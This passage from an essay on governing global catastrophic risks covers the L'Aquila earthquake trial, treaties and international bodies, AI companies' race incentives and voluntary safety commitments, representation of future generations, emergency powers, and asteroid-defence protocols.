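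In an earlier article, *Criminal Law—The Increasing Application of Criminal Law in Disasters and Tragedies*, Binder (2016) described a similar change in environmental law, where prosecutors now bring criminal charges for breaches that once led only to fines. He noted that the charges often depend on how inventive the prosecutor is. An official may therefore struggle to predict which mistakes could lead to prison.

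The best-known case involving scientists followed a series of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila in early 2009. Italy's national commission on major risks met there on 31 March to discuss them. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. In October 2012 a court convicted seven members of the commission of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison (Fioritto 2017, *Science, Scientist and Judges*).

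*The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, which works through the almost 1,000 pages of the court's reasons, explains that the case was about what the commission had told people. Many scientists mistakenly believed that the court had punished their colleagues for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, one of the seven defendants, civil protection official Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that scientists had assured him the situation was good because the tremors were steadily discharging energy. Prosecutors argued that he had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake.

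The reassurance was wrong. The seismologist Thomas Jordan told Discover magazine that small earthquakes can make a large one up to a thousand times more likely, but the chance is still only about 1% a day and falls quickly. If a government ordered an evacuation whenever the chance for the next day reached 1%, no large earthquake would occur that day in 99 cases out of 100. It would have been accurate to say that the danger was much higher than usual but still low, though that gives a family little help in deciding where to sleep.

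In November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six scientists and reduced the sentence of De Bernardinis, the official, to two years. Residents outside shouted "shame" and said that the state had acquitted itself, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World after the appeal that the outcome seemed appropriate, because the man who had publicly played down the risk was guilty and the scientists who had analysed it were not. The Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement by INGV, Italy's geophysics institute. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

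At L'Aquila, each of the three kinds of responsibility lay with someone or something different. The earthquake and weak buildings killed people, the commission had a duty to advise them well, and only one man was finally held liable, for what he said on television. Prosecutors blamed the commission's statements for only 29 of the deaths, presumably because they had to link each one to the reassurance. Nobody could make such a link between one adviser's words and a global famine.

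After the first verdict, many seismologists warned that experts would stop speaking openly. This is plausible because an adviser who wrongly reassures people may go to prison, while one who wrongly alarms them loses only some reputation. That could make advisers say nothing, or warn about everything until people stop listening. The acquittals removed much of the threat, though the six scientists had spent two years facing prison sentences. None of these accounts measures whether Italian experts became less candid.

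Discover reports that US law protects earthquake scientists on similar advisory councils from prosecution. Immunity makes it safer to give honest advice, but it also protects careless advice. One compromise would be to protect experts from prosecution for their analysis, publish that analysis, and hold officials accountable if they misrepresent it. The final result in Italy is close to this.

Liability is a weak protection against extinction, because a company can lose no more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue it. Suppose that a company with assets of $100 billion runs an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Even if each of eight billion lives is worth only $1 million, the expected harm is $8 trillion. The company's expected payment is at most $100 million, which is 80,000 times too small.

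### States and their treaties

Governments handle pandemics, floods and other smaller disasters, so Sundaram and Mani treat states as responsible for the larger ones by default. They rely on *The Cartography of Global Risk Governance* (2020), in which Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes mapped the treaties and institutions that deal with each hazard. Kemp and Rhodes found that international law covers several hazards, but usually inadequately, because the institutions often have no clear way to make states comply. The table follows Sundaram and Mani's account of the main agreements.

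| Hazard | Main agreements and bodies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | No inspections and a very small budget |
| Pandemics | World Health Organization (WHO), International Health Regulations | Nobody enforces the regulations |
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970), ban treaty (2017) | States with nuclear weapons have not disarmed |
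| Asteroids | Warning network and mission-planning group | Unsettled law on deflection devices |
| Artificial intelligence | Many proposals | Large gaps in governance |
| Several hazards at once | Hardly anything | No policy for shared causes and weaknesses |

The states that create a danger sometimes control enforcement of the rules meant to reduce it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and commits them to disarm. The United Nations Security Council is supposed to enforce the treaty, but the same five states are its permanent members and can veto any resolution. The Council has acted against countries that tried to acquire nuclear weapons but has never enforced the duty to disarm.

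The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking it, in the first formal complaint filed with the Security Council under the convention. The council rejected Russia's call for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence. The system arguably worked in that case, but Russia could have vetoed an investigation into itself.

Agreements can also lapse. The United States and Russia own well over 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, and they have left several treaties that limited those weapons. New START, the last treaty capping their arsenals, expired in February 2026. Other states have little say in these decisions. Treaties keep nuclear weapons out of the southern hemisphere, but people there could still go hungry if smoke from a nuclear war in the north blocked sunlight.

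Kemp and Rhodes found the largest gaps in the governance of what they call drivers and vulnerabilities, the conditions that let a hazard become a catastrophe. For example, a convention may ban a weapon made from a virus, but no treaty makes anyone responsible for the world's dependence on a few grain exporters. They recommend that the United Nations study extreme scenarios more often and check that action on one hazard doesn't make another worse. Sundaram and Mani attribute the neglect partly to politicians, who gain little from preventing a disaster that may not happen in their lifetimes, and partly to people's tendency to expect to survive the next danger because they have survived every one so far.

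The United States has tried to deal with several hazards together through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the government to assess threats that could destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm civilisation, and to include them in national disaster planning. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. It examined six hazards, from supervolcanoes to artificial intelligence, and judged in its 2024 report that the overall danger would probably grow over the following decade. The act requires the government to study the risks and plan for them but not to reduce them, so a government could comply fully while building more nuclear weapons.

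### International bodies

Covid-19 showed how little an international body can do if states prefer to act alone. The WHO declared an international emergency, gave advice and became the main source of public information. The regulations behind the declaration are legally binding, but the recommendations that follow it are not. Many countries had only partly applied the regulations, did not know them well enough or deliberately ignored them. Most governments chose their own school closures, mask rules and travel bans, and some airlines cut countries off by cancelling flights.

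Negotiators finished the text of a pandemic agreement in April 2025, after more than three years of often bitter talks, and the World Health Assembly adopted it in May. The agreement covers prevention, supply chains, and the sharing of technology and dangerous pathogens. Member states left the detailed rules on sharing pathogens for a later annex, and countries could not ratify the agreement until that annex was settled.

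In 2023, the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council published a briefing note on hazards that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes. In it, they call for a better understanding of extreme scenarios. Their call may encourage governments to plan for these scenarios, but neither body can order governments to act.

The General Assembly has mostly created ways to gather evidence and hold discussions. It adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on artificial intelligence and a regular dialogue between governments, and it has also voted for a study of the effects of nuclear war. Such panels can make it harder for governments to deny a danger, as the climate panel has since 1988, but emissions continued to rise over that time.

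Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) summarises the Global Challenges Foundation's latest survey, which calls for better global governance of climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, the use of artificial intelligence in military decisions, and asteroids. The list does not include natural pandemics or civilian artificial intelligence, because even a foundation that wants catastrophic risks governed globally has to choose which ones to put first.

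### Companies that warn of the danger they may create

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which all develop advanced artificial intelligence, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from the technology should be a global priority. If they are right about the risk, their companies have an unusually clear responsibility for it, because the companies would be among its direct causes, know their own systems better than any regulator does, and could stop developing them.

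The usual defence is that a less careful rival would carry on, though every company can believe that it is the careful one. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if a reckless competitor builds the most powerful system first, and a 6% chance if it does so itself. Joining the race then seems to reduce the risk by four percentage points. But if one more competitor makes everybody hurry, and so adds five points to both figures, the risk is 11% even if the careful company wins, compared with 10% if it had stayed out.

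At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set limits on the risk they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep it within those limits. The promise was not legally binding, and a company could withdraw it. Each company would also choose its own limits and judge whether its own system met them. A company that decides whether its main product is safe to sell has a much larger conflict of interest than the one in SPICE, a geoengineering project that cancelled a test spraying water from a balloon partly because one investigator had applied for a patent.

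A binding promise would need somebody outside the company who could inspect the system and stop the work. In a literature review described by Sundaram and Mani, Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos sorted proposals for international institutions on artificial intelligence into seven kinds. Some would build scientific or political agreement, coordinate national rules, run joint research or share the benefits. Only two kinds, those that enforce restrictions and those that respond to emergencies, might directly make a company stop. These two would also require states to give up the most control.

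### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Even a perfectly informed regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori (2019), in *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk*, argue that the failure to make this decision contributed to what went wrong at L'Aquila. Scientists can estimate how likely an earthquake of each size is, but their estimates form a continuous range, so somebody has to choose the level at which a town strengthens its houses or evacuates. The choice depends on what people value and what they can afford. The European Commission called this choice "an eminently political responsibility" in 2000.

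Di Bucci and colleagues conclude that politicians should make the choice openly, with the community taking part and the costs, benefits and values written down. If politicians don't choose, an adviser has to, as could have happened during the Fukushima accident, and a court may rule years later that the adviser chose wrongly. Co-author Mauro Dolce was among the defendants acquitted in the L'Aquila earthquake trial, so he had a personal interest in placing the duty on politicians, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

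No worldwide electorate exists to vote on a project that endangers everyone. Jack Stilgoe, whose work Currie discusses, argues that cooling the planet would itself be an experiment on everyone on Earth. The rules of medical research would then seem to require everyone's informed consent. But if a single refusal could stop a project, nobody could ever approve one, even to deflect an asteroid. Not cooling the planet would also expose people to a danger they had not agreed to. Requiring everyone's consent is therefore too strict, but it is a useful reminder of how many people have no say when one country or company decides.

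Future people cannot vote or consent. In a paper for the 2018 special issue, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan surveyed how various countries represent them. They recommended an all-party group on future generations in the British parliament and launched it in January 2018. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it might be a step towards a permanent institution. The group could draw attention to the subject, but such groups are informal and have no power over legislation.

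Stronger bodies have had mixed results. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. Hungary appointed a separate ombudsman in 2008, then made the post a deputy to its general ombudsman a few years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government abandoned a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though it also cited the cost. These cases suggest that a representative of future generations can influence ordinary decisions and that a parliament may remove one who becomes inconvenient, but they give hardly any evidence about existential risks.

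The representative also has to guess what future people would want. Someone who holds the total view might speak for the trillions who could exist if humanity survives, while someone with a person-affecting view would speak only for those who will exist anyway. Both could claim to represent future people but vote differently on the same project.

Cremer and Kemp would give decisions about existential risk to citizens' assemblies. The closest precedents deal with climate policy. In 2019 and 2020, a French assembly of 150 people, chosen largely by lottery, produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions. President Macron had promised to pass most of them on unchanged, but the government weakened or rejected many. The assembly showed that ordinary citizens can work through a technical subject in some detail, but also that an assembly without legal power depends on politicians to keep their word.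 No national assembly could represent people in other countries, who would share the consequences of a catastrophe.

### Emergency powers

A government that claims to be preventing extinction can make almost any measure look proportionate. If a surveillance programme lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Few ordinary policies save that many lives, and most voters could not check the figure, especially if the government kept the evidence secret to avoid an information hazard.

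The same reasoning also counts against such powers, because a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. If the programme raised the chance of one by 1 in 1,000, it would add ten times as much existential risk as it removed. Nobody can measure either number well, but a government's calculation is incomplete if it includes only the risk removed.

Some measures would be hard to end even if everyone wanted to. Bronislaw Szerszynski and colleagues, whom Currie cites, argue that cooling the planet with reflective particles suits undemocratic government better than democratic government. One authority would have to control the temperature for everyone. Because stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming, that authority could claim for decades that it was too dangerous to remove. An ordinary state of emergency can have an end date, and a parliament can refuse to renew it.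 Those safeguards would work poorly for a power that nobody could safely switch off, so any refusal or limits would have to come before the cooling began.

### Acting before people agree

People who expect a catastrophe soon may reply that there is no time for public deliberation or for treaties, which can take decades to negotiate. Engineers don't wait for a citizens' assembly before acting on a dangerous fault. Currie reports that the Oxford Geoengineering Programme made a version of this argument in 2011. If scientists do no research until everyone agrees, a desperate government may later use an untested method, or the world may go without one that would have worked. Waiting is also a decision, and the people who make it weren't elected by the whole world either.

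The argument for experts acting on their own is strongest for cheap, reversible steps, such as computer models, monitoring and warnings. It is much weaker for irreversible steps, because a mistaken expert would have decided for everybody. The expert who acts first may also be the one who has most overestimated the benefits, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Planetary defence, the work of protecting the Earth from asteroids, shows how experts can act quickly under rules that others have already accepted. After recommendations to the United Nations in 2013, scientists and space agencies formed an international warning network and a group to plan missions. They agreed in advance that a chance of impact above 1% would trigger a response, so no scientist would have to decide alone whether such a risk was worth mentioning. In late 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4,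 whose estimated chance of hitting the Earth passed that level. The network informed governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025.

Agreeing on how to respond to asteroids is easier than agreeing on artificial intelligence, because astronomers can calculate an orbit and no country or company profits from an impact. AI developers disagree about what to measure, and some would lose money if they had to stop. They and their governments could still agree in advance on which test results would trigger a pause and who would decide when it ended. Even for asteroids, lawyers are still working out which deflection devices international law would allow in space, and this will be much harder to settle calmly once an asteroid is on its way.
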